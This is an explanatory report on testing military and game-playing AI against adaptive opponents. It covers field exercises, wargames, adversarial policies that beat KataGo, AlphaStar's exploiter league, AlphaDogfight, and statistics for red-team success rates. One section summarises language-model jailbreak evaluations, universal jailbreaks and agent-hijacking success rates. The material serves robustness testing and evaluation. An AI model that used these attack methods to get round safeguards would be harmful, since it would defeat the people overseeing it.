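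Finally, the enemy must be allowed to win. An early defeat could end the exercise on the first afternoon of a five-day range booking, wasting the remaining time. Umpires can restore the losing side and continue, as they did at Hohenfels, so long as they first record the defeat and include it in the reported results.

### A five-day trial of the invented helicopter

Suppose the army has a range with villages, woods and farm tracks, and a helicopter searches the whole area twice a day, in the morning and towards evening. The opposing force has 20 trucks. Sixteen are free trucks, and the enemy commander decides where they go. The other four are control trucks, whose drivers park in the open or by the road according to a fixed plan and take no part in the enemy's discussions. Each day the helicopter has 32 chances to find a free truck and eight to find a control truck.

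After each flight, umpires tell the enemy commander which free trucks the unit reported accurately enough for artillery to hit. Those trucks count as losses, then return for the next flight. The software stays the same all week. The results in the table are invented too.

| Day | What the enemy side may do | What the helicopter's unit may do | Free trucks reported, of 32 | Control trucks reported, of 8 |
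|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park and drive as it normally would | Follow normal procedures | 29 | 7 |
| 2 | Use nets, mud and buildings, knowing which trucks were hit | Follow normal procedures | 22 | 7 |
| 3 | Keep what worked and add plywood decoys | Follow normal procedures | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | Anything within the safety rules | Change heights, angles and flying hours | 20 | 7 |
| 5 | The same, plus printed boards from the red team's full-access search | The same as on day 4 | 15 | 7 |

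The unit found 91 per cent of the free trucks on day one and 44 per cent on day three. It reported 36 of the 40 control trucks over the week, with little change from day to day, which suggests that neither the weather nor the operators caused the fall. If it had found only four control trucks on day three, testers would have had to attribute part of the fall to something else, such as haze or an overheated camera.

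On day four the unit recovered some of its losses without any new software, which suggests that better tactics are part of the remedy. The boards on day five may have brought the figure down again, but the drivers also had another night to think. The commander could separate the two effects by fitting boards to a random half of the free trucks.

Over the five days the unit reported 100 of 160 free trucks, or 62.5 per cent. That average is a poor summary because nobody was trying to hide on one of those days. The army should report the daily results in order, along with the decoys that fooled the operator on day three. If it can, it should also repeat the trial with a different opposing force, because another group may find a trick that this one missed and a single week is a small sample.

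### Heat, hills and the enemy at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 the US Army tested new technology on a large scale against a free-playing opponent in Project Convergence Capstone 6, which put the 4th Infantry Division against Blackhorse at Fort Irwin. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that it ran from 20 to 29 July and involved more than 90 technologies. The exercise centred on Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that combines dozens of applications and uses AI to help commanders plan.

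In October the Wall Street Journal reported that much of the equipment had disappointed. A detailed Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), reports 9,700 soldiers and a temperature close to 43°C. Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* adds that Blackhorse was playing the Chinese army. Both articles attribute the failures to heat, terrain, batteries and the army's own arrangements, and none to the enemy.

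DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days at the exercise, describes some enemy interference. The table combines these accounts with Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Heat | Servers overheated, batteries ran flat and would not charge, and an Anduril drone had to land |
| Wind and terrain | Gusts could drive a drone into a hillside, and drones lost their link behind ridges |
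| The army's own arrangements | Crews shared airspace and had short flying windows; five drones turned back when helicopters carrying senior officers arrived |
| The enemy | Jamming disturbed drones' video until crews flew higher |
| Not established | Some soldiers temporarily lost parts of NGC2 through connection problems; one type of drone took ten minutes to launch |

The heat failures also show that fixed tests can miss problems. Anduril, which makes the drone, said it had already tested the drone in high and low temperatures. But soldiers found that it overheated if they kept it hovering to look for targets, and Anduril had to give them a list of steps to follow when this happened. Soldiers also laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over hot equipment. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the general responsible for the network said the army already knew about some limits of commercial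 equipment, and wanted to see what soldiers could do for themselves before paying four times as much for tougher versions.

An enemy can take advantage of the way heat and ridges interfere with drones. If Blackhorse's commander had noticed that drones came down around midday or lost their link behind a certain hill, it would have made sense to move vehicles at that hour or behind that hill. The published accounts don't show whether Blackhorse did this. A tester could find out from the flight records by comparing where the enemy moved on the first and last days.

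The breakdowns also limited what the army could learn about the enemy, since a drone that had landed to cool down could not be tested against a jammer. According to 凤凰网, crews often flew the drones by hand, without AI assistance, and for no more than half the drones' maximum endurance. DefenseScoop found that some drones could track targets automatically, but that soldiers identified the targets themselves from the video. The exercise therefore produced little evidence on whether Blackhorse could fool the drones' AI, because the AI was seldom used.

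In the one clear instance of enemy interference, crews overcame jamming by flying the drone higher. This would count as a success for the drone in a simple test, but the result is also ambiguous. A higher drone may be easier to spot, its camera captures less detail, and an opponent who knew that crews always climbed could plan for it. Nobody has reported a second round in which Blackhorse responded to the climb.

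Blackhorse inflicted losses. One platoon leader told DefenseScoop that he was down to a single armoured vehicle on the first day. He and his soldiers then set up a drone in a corner of the valley and used it to destroy passing vehicles without exposing themselves. The drone succeeded against a live enemy, though this is one officer's account of one fight.

Two decisions about the exercise make its failures harder to explain. The army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This was realistic, but it meant the manufacturers couldn't tell whether a fault came from the equipment or the operator. One manufacturer also complained that it had very little time to train the soldiers. A practice week beforehand and neutral technicians on the range would have removed much of the doubt while keeping most of the realism.

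The enemy in the NGC2 exercise was partly a computer simulation. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's public news service, describes how a simulation team generated extra friendly and enemy forces. The team's leader said the main benefit was a large, adjustable flow of messages across the network. Heavy traffic tests whether a network can carry the load, but not what happens when someone attacks the busiest link at the worst moment. The team hoped to model non-kinetic effects, such as jamming and cyberattacks, more fully in the next exercise.

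More than 100 assessors recorded results in the field. The army's test command told DefenseScoop that it had concentrated on NGC2 and compared soldiers' complaints with the software's logs to find the causes. As of 11 August, it was still working on the results and had none to share. The logs would be the best available evidence of how much of the trouble was caused by the enemy rather than the desert.

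### Wargames as tests of planning software

Many military AI tools sort intelligence, suggest targets or draft courses of action, which are outline plans for a commander to choose from. Testing such a tool in the field would mean moving a division for every plan it produced, so a wargame is a more practical way to give it an opponent.

The people who play the enemy in a wargame are called the red cell. They need to know how the real enemy fights and have a reason to try hard, so organisers often use intelligence officers or retired commanders. For a test of planning software, the red cell should also include someone who understands the software, because a clever enemy would attack the information the software relies on. In the helicopter example, Red could hide its trucks beside one road so that the road looks empty on the planner's map, then wait for the tool to send a column down it.

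Adjudication means deciding what happens when the two sides' moves meet. Umpires may follow fixed rules with tables of odds and dice, rely on their own judgement, or use a computer model. Fixed rules make games easier to compare, but players may learn to exploit them. Expert judgement works better for unexpected moves but depends more on who is judging. A computer model handles the detail of a large battle, but it may favour the tactics Blue already believes in if Blue's staff wrote its assumptions.

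Umpires can use field trials to set the odds that a truck appears on Blue's map. In the invented five-day trial, the unit reported 47 per cent of the free trucks on the last day, so the umpires could use that figure. They should roll once for each group of trucks, not for each truck, because one trick tends to hide a whole group. Using the 91 per cent from day one would give the planning tool a much clearer picture than it would have against the same enemy a week later.

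Repeated games show whether a red cell can learn the software's habits. Suppose one staff plans with the software and another without it, and each plays the same red cell 12 times. The staff with the software gets its column through in five of the first six games and two of the last six. The other staff succeeds in four of the first six and four of the last six. The totals, seven and eight, are nearly equal, but the red cell may have learned to predict the software's plans. Twelve games per staff are too few to rule out luck, so testers should ask the red cell what it noticed and check its explanation against the plans. A program trained to play the red side could run far more games, though only within the rules of its simulation.

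### Millennium Challenge 2002

Officers and analysts still argue about Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in which the enemy side won unexpectedly early. US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on the exercise, which took place in July and August 2002. It had about 13,500 participants and combined live troops with computer simulation. Blue, representing the United States, tested new methods against Red, a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. One of these methods was Operational Net Assessment, which guided planning with databases and an analysis of the enemy as a set of connected systems.

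Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. He expected Blue to intercept his radio messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue's fleet approached and Blue issued an ultimatum, he struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats, "sinking" sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

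According to Van Riper, officials then restricted him until he could no longer fight. He said they ordered Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and stopped Red from shooting at the aircraft carrying Blue's troops. He gave up his command during the exercise and later objected that officials were claiming support for concepts that nobody had properly tested.

General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended restoring the fleet by arguing that leaving Blue dead on the first day would have wasted nearly two weeks of experiments. Live units had also arrived on fixed dates for landings and parachute drops, which could not take place if Red had already destroyed the force meant to carry them out. On this account, the exercise had purposes besides testing Blue against an unrestricted enemy, and such an enemy would have prevented all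 of them.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Pace's argument justifies bringing the ships back, since the defeat had already happened and the staff could study it. It is a much weaker justification for ordering Red to expose its radars, because that order changed the result of the later fighting. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions on Red had grown until the outcome was scripted, ensuring a Blue victory. Troops could still train and rehearse procedures in the later stages, but those stages could not show that Blue's methods would beat an enemy who fought back.

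### AI battle plans without an enemy

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third, DASH 3, seven development teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators to produce courses of action, such as a route for a bomber together with its refuelling and electronic support. The Air Force reported that the AI planning tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tools' plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for people, according to DVIDS.

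This compares the best machines with typical human performance, which exaggerates the difference. The Air Force's account does not give the number of plans or explain how judges decided which were viable. A lieutenant who took part estimated that some of the tools' suggestions were about 80 per cent complete and a good starting point for people to improve.

The account also describes no opposing side, such as a red cell that saw the plans, tried to deceive the tools or moved its forces in response. The operators worked through a simulated combat scenario, and organisers added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. On the published evidence, the 97 per cent score therefore applies to plans that nobody contested. It may show that the tools respect fuel limits, timing and the known positions of enemy defences, but it can't show how often the plans would succeed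 once the enemy moved those defences.

A later two-week DASH event doesn't seem to have filled this gap. ExecutiveGov reports that the event measured operators' workload and tested how well different companies' tools worked together. An officer from a space aggressor squadron spoke about the results, but the report mentions no enemy side. At African Lion, an exercise in Morocco, an American officer told CBS News (2026) that AI had helped cut one targeting decision from two or three hours to three minutes. That figure also measures speed, and the CBS report describes no opponent in the drill.

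Faster planning could help against an adaptive opponent. If a staff needs 19 minutes to plan, the enemy may move before the plan is ready. A staff that needs one minute can plan again after the move. But this depends on the tool detecting the move, and an enemy who feeds it false reports could make it produce bad plans just as quickly.

Army researchers have since tried COA-GPT, a planning tool that drafts courses of action, in an exercise with a live enemy. U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the trial, which took place at Fort Irwin in July. The article appeared on 24 July, halfway through the exercise, too early to report how the plans fared against Blackhorse.

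The Air Force could test its tools against an enemy without holding a field exercise in the desert. Judges would rate each plan as they do now, then give a red cell ten minutes to respond to Blue's first moves and rate the plan again. The tool and the human planners could both revise their plans under a time limit, and the red cell would keep its notes for the next game. If the tools still outperformed the human planners after several rounds, the Air Force would have much better grounds for trusting them in a war.

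## Opponents trained by machine to find weaknesses

Because a computer program can play against a new system millions of times in simulation, testers can train one solely to beat that system. Troops can fight the system for only a week or two before they have to go home. The best evidence on trained opponents comes from games, where researchers can measure results over thousands of matches. Fewer military examples are public, and most involve air combat.

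### Freezing the system and training against it

These opponents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program takes an action in a simulation, which returns the new situation and sometimes a reward, such as a point for a win. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that turns each situation into an action, so that it collects more reward. The testers' procedure has five steps:

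1. Freeze the system under test, so that its parameters can't change while the opponent trains.
2. Train an opponent that earns reward only for beating the frozen system.
3. Study the games the opponent wins and record the flaw it uses.
4. Retrain or redesign the system to remove the flaw, and freeze the new version.
5. Train a new opponent against that version, and compare how much training it needs and how often it wins.

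Suppose the army freezes the invented helicopter's vehicle-finding software and connects it to a simulation of farmland with 20 trucks. Before each simulated flight, the opponent chooses where each truck parks, which way it faces and whether it sits under a net. The opponent earns a point for every truck the software fails to report. At first it parks the trucks at random, and the software reports 18 of them. After several hundred thousand flights, the software reports only 9. The army can see from the logs that the opponent has started parking trucks nose to tail, which makes the software draw one box round two of them.

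Engineers check the trick with real trucks, add pictures of it to the training data and freeze the new version. The army then trains a new opponent to look for the next flaw, and keeps the old opponent as a fixed test.

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how badly a system does against the opponent best suited to beating it. For a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

```
X(s) = V − min over o in O of u(s, o)
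```

The system is s, and O is the set of all opponents the rules allow. The system's average result against opponent o is u(s, o), counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value of the game, V, is the average result that perfect play guarantees against any opponent, which is 0 in an even game. The difference between average and worst-case loss takes the same form here, except that the enemy now chooses an entire strategy.

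Rock-paper-scissors shows how a player can have a high average win rate and still be highly exploitable. In a hypothetical club of 100 members, 80 always play scissors, 15 always play rock and 5 always play paper. One newcomer always plays rock, and another picks each option at random a third of the time.

| Newcomer | Wins against club members | Average result against the club | Result against the best-suited opponent | Exploitability |
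|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 80% | +0.75 | −1 | 1 |
| Random | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A club that chose its champion by win rate would pick the first newcomer, who always plays rock and so loses every game to anyone who notices and plays paper. Nobody can exploit the second newcomer, but the second newcomer can't take advantage of the members' bad habits either.

Computers can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed training an opponent by search and reinforcement learning and using its results as an estimate. The estimate is a lower bound, because a better opponent might win even if the trained one loses.

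### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used this approach on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go. In this board game, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo had learned by playing against itself (self-play). Before each move it searches ahead, and researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines.

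The opponent could make only legal moves. In training it had gray-box access, so it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. An untrained opponent would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, so the team first trained it against an early, weak version and moved to stronger ones as it improved. When the opponent searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

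The first opponent was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Human players would normally agree to remove the opponent's scattered stones as dead, so this weakness depended largely on the rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games.

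They trained a second opponent against the repaired program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. The table shows how the second opponent did against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing repair.

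| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. If the game is even, the opponent's 97.3 per cent win rate implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. KataGo did better when it searched more, but at 10 million visits a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The opponent used 600 visits per move throughout and about 14 per cent as much training compute as KataGo.

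The opponent plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Testers who picked strong players to challenge KataGo would never have picked this one, and the weakness did not show in KataGo's record against professionals. As far as Wang and colleagues know, the enthusiasts and professionals who had used the program since 2019 had not found it either.

Humans could copy the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other strong programs. The trained opponent, which chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, won only 6.1 per cent of games against one of these programs, Leela Zero, and 3.5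 per cent against another, ELF OpenGo.

The attack is worrying for an army because a person could use it after reading some game records, even though finding it took years of processor time.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. Soon afterwards, the opponent won none of 50 games against an updated network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the updated networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

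Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developer's own, a version of KataGo with more than a year of extra training. For the second, the team trained an opponent to beat KataGo and then retrained KataGo, and repeated this nine times. In each round KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type had caused the weakness. All three lost to newly trained opponents.

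| Defended program | New opponent's method | Program's search | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones, then revives a dead group | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the loop | Ring, by the loop's final opponent | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| After nine rounds of the loop | Ring, by an opponent from outside the loop | 512 visits | 81% |
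| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The version from the nine-round loop would have passed a fixed test easily, because it won nearly every game against each opponent it had trained against. The outside opponent, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, needed less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing to beat it. But that opponent won only 4 per cent of games when the program searched 4,096 positions, so the defence had some value. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences made attacks harder but never impossible.

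The experiment also shows that a weak opponent can make a system look more robust than it is. Three of the intermediate versions looked unusually robust, but the researchers think the opponents in those rounds had got stuck in training. The loop's final opponent beat those versions too.

Defending against any one known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks used 18 times as much as training the defences. The team thinks a program trained on enough different attacks might eventually be safe, and suggests looking for faster ways to find new attacks. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which may make it stronger, but the team's own transformer was still vulnerable to the ring attack. The strongest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so later ones may be harder to beat.

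### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

Self-play may be part of the cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program whose only opponent chooses moves the same way has little incentive to explore, and may never meet the position that would expose its mistake. Self-play can also cycle without improving the program, as when it learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock.

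DeepMind, the AI company, faced both problems with AlphaStar, a program for StarCraft II, a computer game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a training league with three kinds of player. It had 12 learning agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, played past and present members of the league. They met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
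- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find weaknesses for them to fix.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league, including its past members.

The developers periodically reset the exploiters to an earlier stage, partly to keep them from all finding the same trick. An exploiter didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general. When an agent reached a set point, the developers added a frozen copy of it to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. All the agents began by imitating human games, because random exploration would almost never discover a strategy that takes thousands of correct steps.

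In a smaller experiment, the developers tested this design with parts removed. Adding main exploiters and then league exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693 and then 1,824. A score for how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose much more, from 6 to 35 to 62 per cent. The ratings of plain self-play and a mixed method were close, at 1,519 and 1,540, but plain self-play's worst win rate against its own earlier versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the alternatives.

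AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. It played anonymously against opponents chosen by the game's matching system, so no one could study it over a series of games. Vinyals and colleagues write that this test does not directly measure how easily repeat opponents could exploit it. Other researchers later reported that the main agent was vulnerable to some uncommon strategies. Exploiters inside a league probably reduce a program's weaknesses, but testers still need an opponent from outside the league.

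### AlphaDogfight, 2020

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials tested whether AI could learn to fly simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between two aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest for eight teams. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the laboratory also built the practice opponents. The simplest flew straight and level whatever happened, others followed scripts, and the most advanced learned by self-play against saved earlier versions of itself.

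Heron Systems, a small company, won the final in August 2020. Its program, Falco, then fought an experienced F-16 instructor known by his call sign, Banger, and won all five fights. Heron had trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*.

Falco's five wins in five fights support only a win rate above about 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If its true chance of winning each fight had been 55 per cent, it would still have won all five about one time in 20 (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). A more cautious two-sided calculation lowers the limit to about 48 per cent. Falco would have needed 29 straight wins to support a rate above 90 per cent. The calculation also treats the five fights as independent, although Banger was learning during them.

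Even the 55 per cent applies only to that pilot under those rules. The simulation gave Falco perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. The designers tried to give Banger the same information through a virtual-reality headset, but he had to read it from a display. He also felt none of the physical forces of hard turns, and those forces would have made a real fight harder for him.

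The simulation's rules suited Falco's main tactic, a precise shot as the two aircraft met nose to nose. An aircraft inflicted damage by keeping its enemy inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, not by firing bullets. The simulation also left out the training rules that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from nearly head-on. Those rules wouldn't apply in war, but Banger said that years of following them had made him reluctant to do either.

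Only Banger could adapt during the contest, because the organisers did not let Falco learn between fights. In the fifth fight he dived towards the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier agents had often dropped below the limit when defending. He survived longer than before, but Heron had fixed that flaw and he lost. More fights might have gone differently. Nobody trained an opponent against the frozen Falco during the final, so the result is weak evidence of how exploitable it was.

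### The X-62A and later military tests

The next stage used a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can fly with safety pilots aboard. In December 2022, its AI fought computer-generated aircraft flown by other AI agents, which the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) calls red-team agents. These flights are the clearest public case of a military flight test with an AI opponent. Training that opponent specifically to beat one frozen version of the X-62A's software would be a further step.

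In September 2023 the AI-flown X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to take over, but that officials declined to say how often the AI had won. They said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI every day between flights, so a count of wins would have combined results from several different programs and been hard to interpret.

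The aircraft has since flown more varied tests. Stickney, in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, dates a successful missile-evasion flight test to 23 February 2026. In another campaign, which ExecutiveGov dates to April 2026, an AI agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights using target information from an infrared sensor, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Using a sensor removes one of AlphaDogfight's most unrealistic conditions, because a sensor can lose a target or be deceived. A planned radar upgrade should allow more complex tests.

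These 2026 flights tested how well an AI pilot performs, and the public accounts describe no opponent trained to find its weaknesses. Armed forces may well be training such opponents in secret. The closest recent example is an academic study, *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which tested programs that defend a simulated computer network. The first attackers followed set search methods. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, new to the defenders, then lowered every defender's score significantly. One possible reason is that the trained attacker favored routes through software flaws, while the earlier attackers had used all routes about equally. The same defender still had the best average, so the comparison between defenders changed less than the scores did.

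### Where the method breaks

An opponent trained in a simulator will use the simulator's mistakes as readily as real tactics if they help it win. If trucks at the edge of the simulated map vanish from the invented helicopter's video, the opponent will park them all there. The KataGo opponent that won by passing early was partly an example of this. Even a good simulator differs from reality, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences between the X-62A's live flights and its simulated ones. Testers therefore need to repeat each important finding on the range, as they do with a red team's printed patterns.

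The opponent is also limited to the actions its designers gave it. In Go, these include every move a human player could make, which helps explain why people could copy the ring attack exactly. In the helicopter simulation, an opponent that can only move, turn and cover trucks will never burn tyres for smoke or drive a truck into a river under a bridge. The Marines who crept up on DARPA's robot in a cardboard box did something that almost no designer would have included.

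The computing required limits how often an army can train such an opponent. Training the one used against KataGo would have taken about six years on one of the data-centre processors the team used, or about three weeks on a hundred of them. AlphaStar's 12 agents each trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days. A detector may take less computing to attack than a Go program, but realistic video takes far more computing to generate than a Go board. An army that gets a new version of its software every three months would have to repeat the training each time, or start from the last opponent, as both KataGo teams often did.

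Reusing an opponent saves money, but the opponent tends to find the same kind of flaw again. Testers should train several from different starting points, in case one gets stuck, and record how much computing each one uses, as a red team records its hours and spending.

Finally, the opponent may not resemble any real enemy. It may know the helicopter's exact path, or need every truck parked to within half a metre. Such results may still be useful, since people learned to use the KataGo opponent's method even though it looked absurd. An opposing force can check them by trying to make the trick work with ordinary trucks, as it tried to do with the printed boards in the invented five-day trial.

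## Deciding how much testing is enough and what the results support

Red teams, opposing forces and trained opponents can always look for one more flaw, but at some point the army has to decide whether to field the equipment. Testers need a rule for when to stop looking and a way to report the result without claiming more than the search supports.

### Success rates and effort

Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, which most readers take to be the share of attacks that worked. Suppose two teams try the same ten methods of hiding a truck from the invented helicopter, and each method works on about 8 per cent of flights. One team tests each method on one flight, and one method works. The other tests each method on 20 flights and counts it as successful if it works at least once, which eight do. The teams report rates of 10 and 80 per cent for the same helicopter and the same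 methods.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found comparisons between methods given unequal numbers of tries in published research on language models. One study reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one. But the new method had 392 tries at each forbidden request, while the older one had a single try. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

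The team also took a model that had looked relatively safe in another comparison and repeated each request 50 times without a jailbreak. When set to answer more randomly, the model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had reached 88 per cent, though a different judge decided what counted as success.

The judge's errors can also distort the measured attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers actually beat half the time. The same judge classifies about 80 per cent of the answers from each correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistake on the two, so the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

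An enemy will also try more than once, so the success rate for single attempts can be lower than the enemy's real chance of success. When US government evaluators repeated their attacks on AI agents, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Testers should report the success rate for one attempt along with the number of attempts, so that readers can work out how much repeated attempts would raise it.

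For some systems, the effort an attack takes is more informative than the rate at which attacks succeed. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) describes a proposal by Leversage and Byres to rate computer systems the way insurers and manufacturers rate safes, by how long a burglar needs to get in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a similar measure. Its experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across many types of harmful request, in every system they tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish one system from another. But according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time they needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a rise from minutes to several hours. That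 would deter a casual user, but a state laboratory can easily spare several hours.

DARPA's ARTE score combines time and cost into one number, which hides the details an officer needs. The table lists what testers should report instead, with invented entries for the helicopter.

| Item | What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the team could see and change, and what the rules forbade | A copy of the weights; no access to the radio links or training data |
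| Effort | Working hours, attempts and computing, including work that failed | Five teams, 40 hours each |
| Skill | The team's training and experience with similar systems | Three teams of vision researchers, two of infantry scouts |
| Time to first success | A figure for each team, including teams that never succeeded | 6, 11 and 23 hours; two teams found nothing |
| Effect on the mission | The unit's performance with and without the attack | 12 trucks reported out of 20, down from 18 |

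Even the hours spent on testing are hard to measure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of safeguards for language models, estimated red-teamers' hours from computer logs. It divided the programme into short intervals, counted a person as working in any interval with at least one query, and chose the interval length that best matched the hours people reported in a survey. The researchers warn that people may have overstated their hours and that heavy traffic may have come from automated scripts. An army can avoid most of these problems by having an observer log the hours.

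Skill matters because an expert can do more in the same 40 hours than a novice. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) calculates the expected time to break into a computer from its known weaknesses and the attacker's skill. Some of the early measurements in this field came from an experiment, described in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), in which undergraduates attacked a computer system. Their times would be a poor guide to how long a professional would take.

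### Ten failed attacks

Suppose a red team tries ten printed boards on truck roofs, and the helicopter finds the truck every time. As with the 300 trials, testers look for the chance of success, p, at which a run of failures this long would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

```
(1 − p)^10 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26
```

Ten failed attacks in a row therefore leave a 95 per cent upper bound of about 26 per cent on the success rate of attacks of that kind. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take 59 failures in a row. Even then, an enemy who tried ten boards, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one success.

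The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Software testers can arrange this. *HAVE* (2026), a system that checks whether attacks on programs work, restores the target computer to the same saved state before each trial. Nobody can do that on a range, where the light changes and an operator who has seen one strange board will recognise the next. The boards also have to be a fair sample of those an enemy would use, and the bound does not apply to nets or barns.

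If an opponent learns from each failure, the assumption of a constant chance of success no longer holds. Suppose the chance is 2 per cent on the first attempt and rises by two points each time, reaching 20 per cent on the tenth. All ten attempts would still fail about 31 per cent of the time, and the testers would then report the 26 per cent bound. If the opponent kept learning at the same pace, there would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the next ten attempts succeeded.

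### Three breaks in five attempts

Now suppose the army gives five teams 40 hours each to find a reliable way of hiding a truck. Three succeed, after 6, 11 and 23 hours, and the other two run out of time. The simplest model assumes a constant rate, meaning that a team that hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of doing so in the next hour however long it has been working. The estimate is then the total time searched divided by the number of successes:

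```
mean time to a break = (6 + 11 + 23 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 120 / 3 = 40 hours
```

The two unsuccessful teams contribute 80 of the 120 hours. *HAVE* calculates the time to compromise from successful trials only. Doing that here would give about 13 hours and make the helicopter look three times as easy to beat.

A typical team would need less than the mean of 40 hours. Under this model, half of all teams would succeed within 28 hours and 63 per cent within 40. Five teams working separately would on average produce their first success after eight hours, and the enemy needs only one success. The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on three successes, and a 95 per cent interval for the mean runs from roughly 14 to 190 hours.

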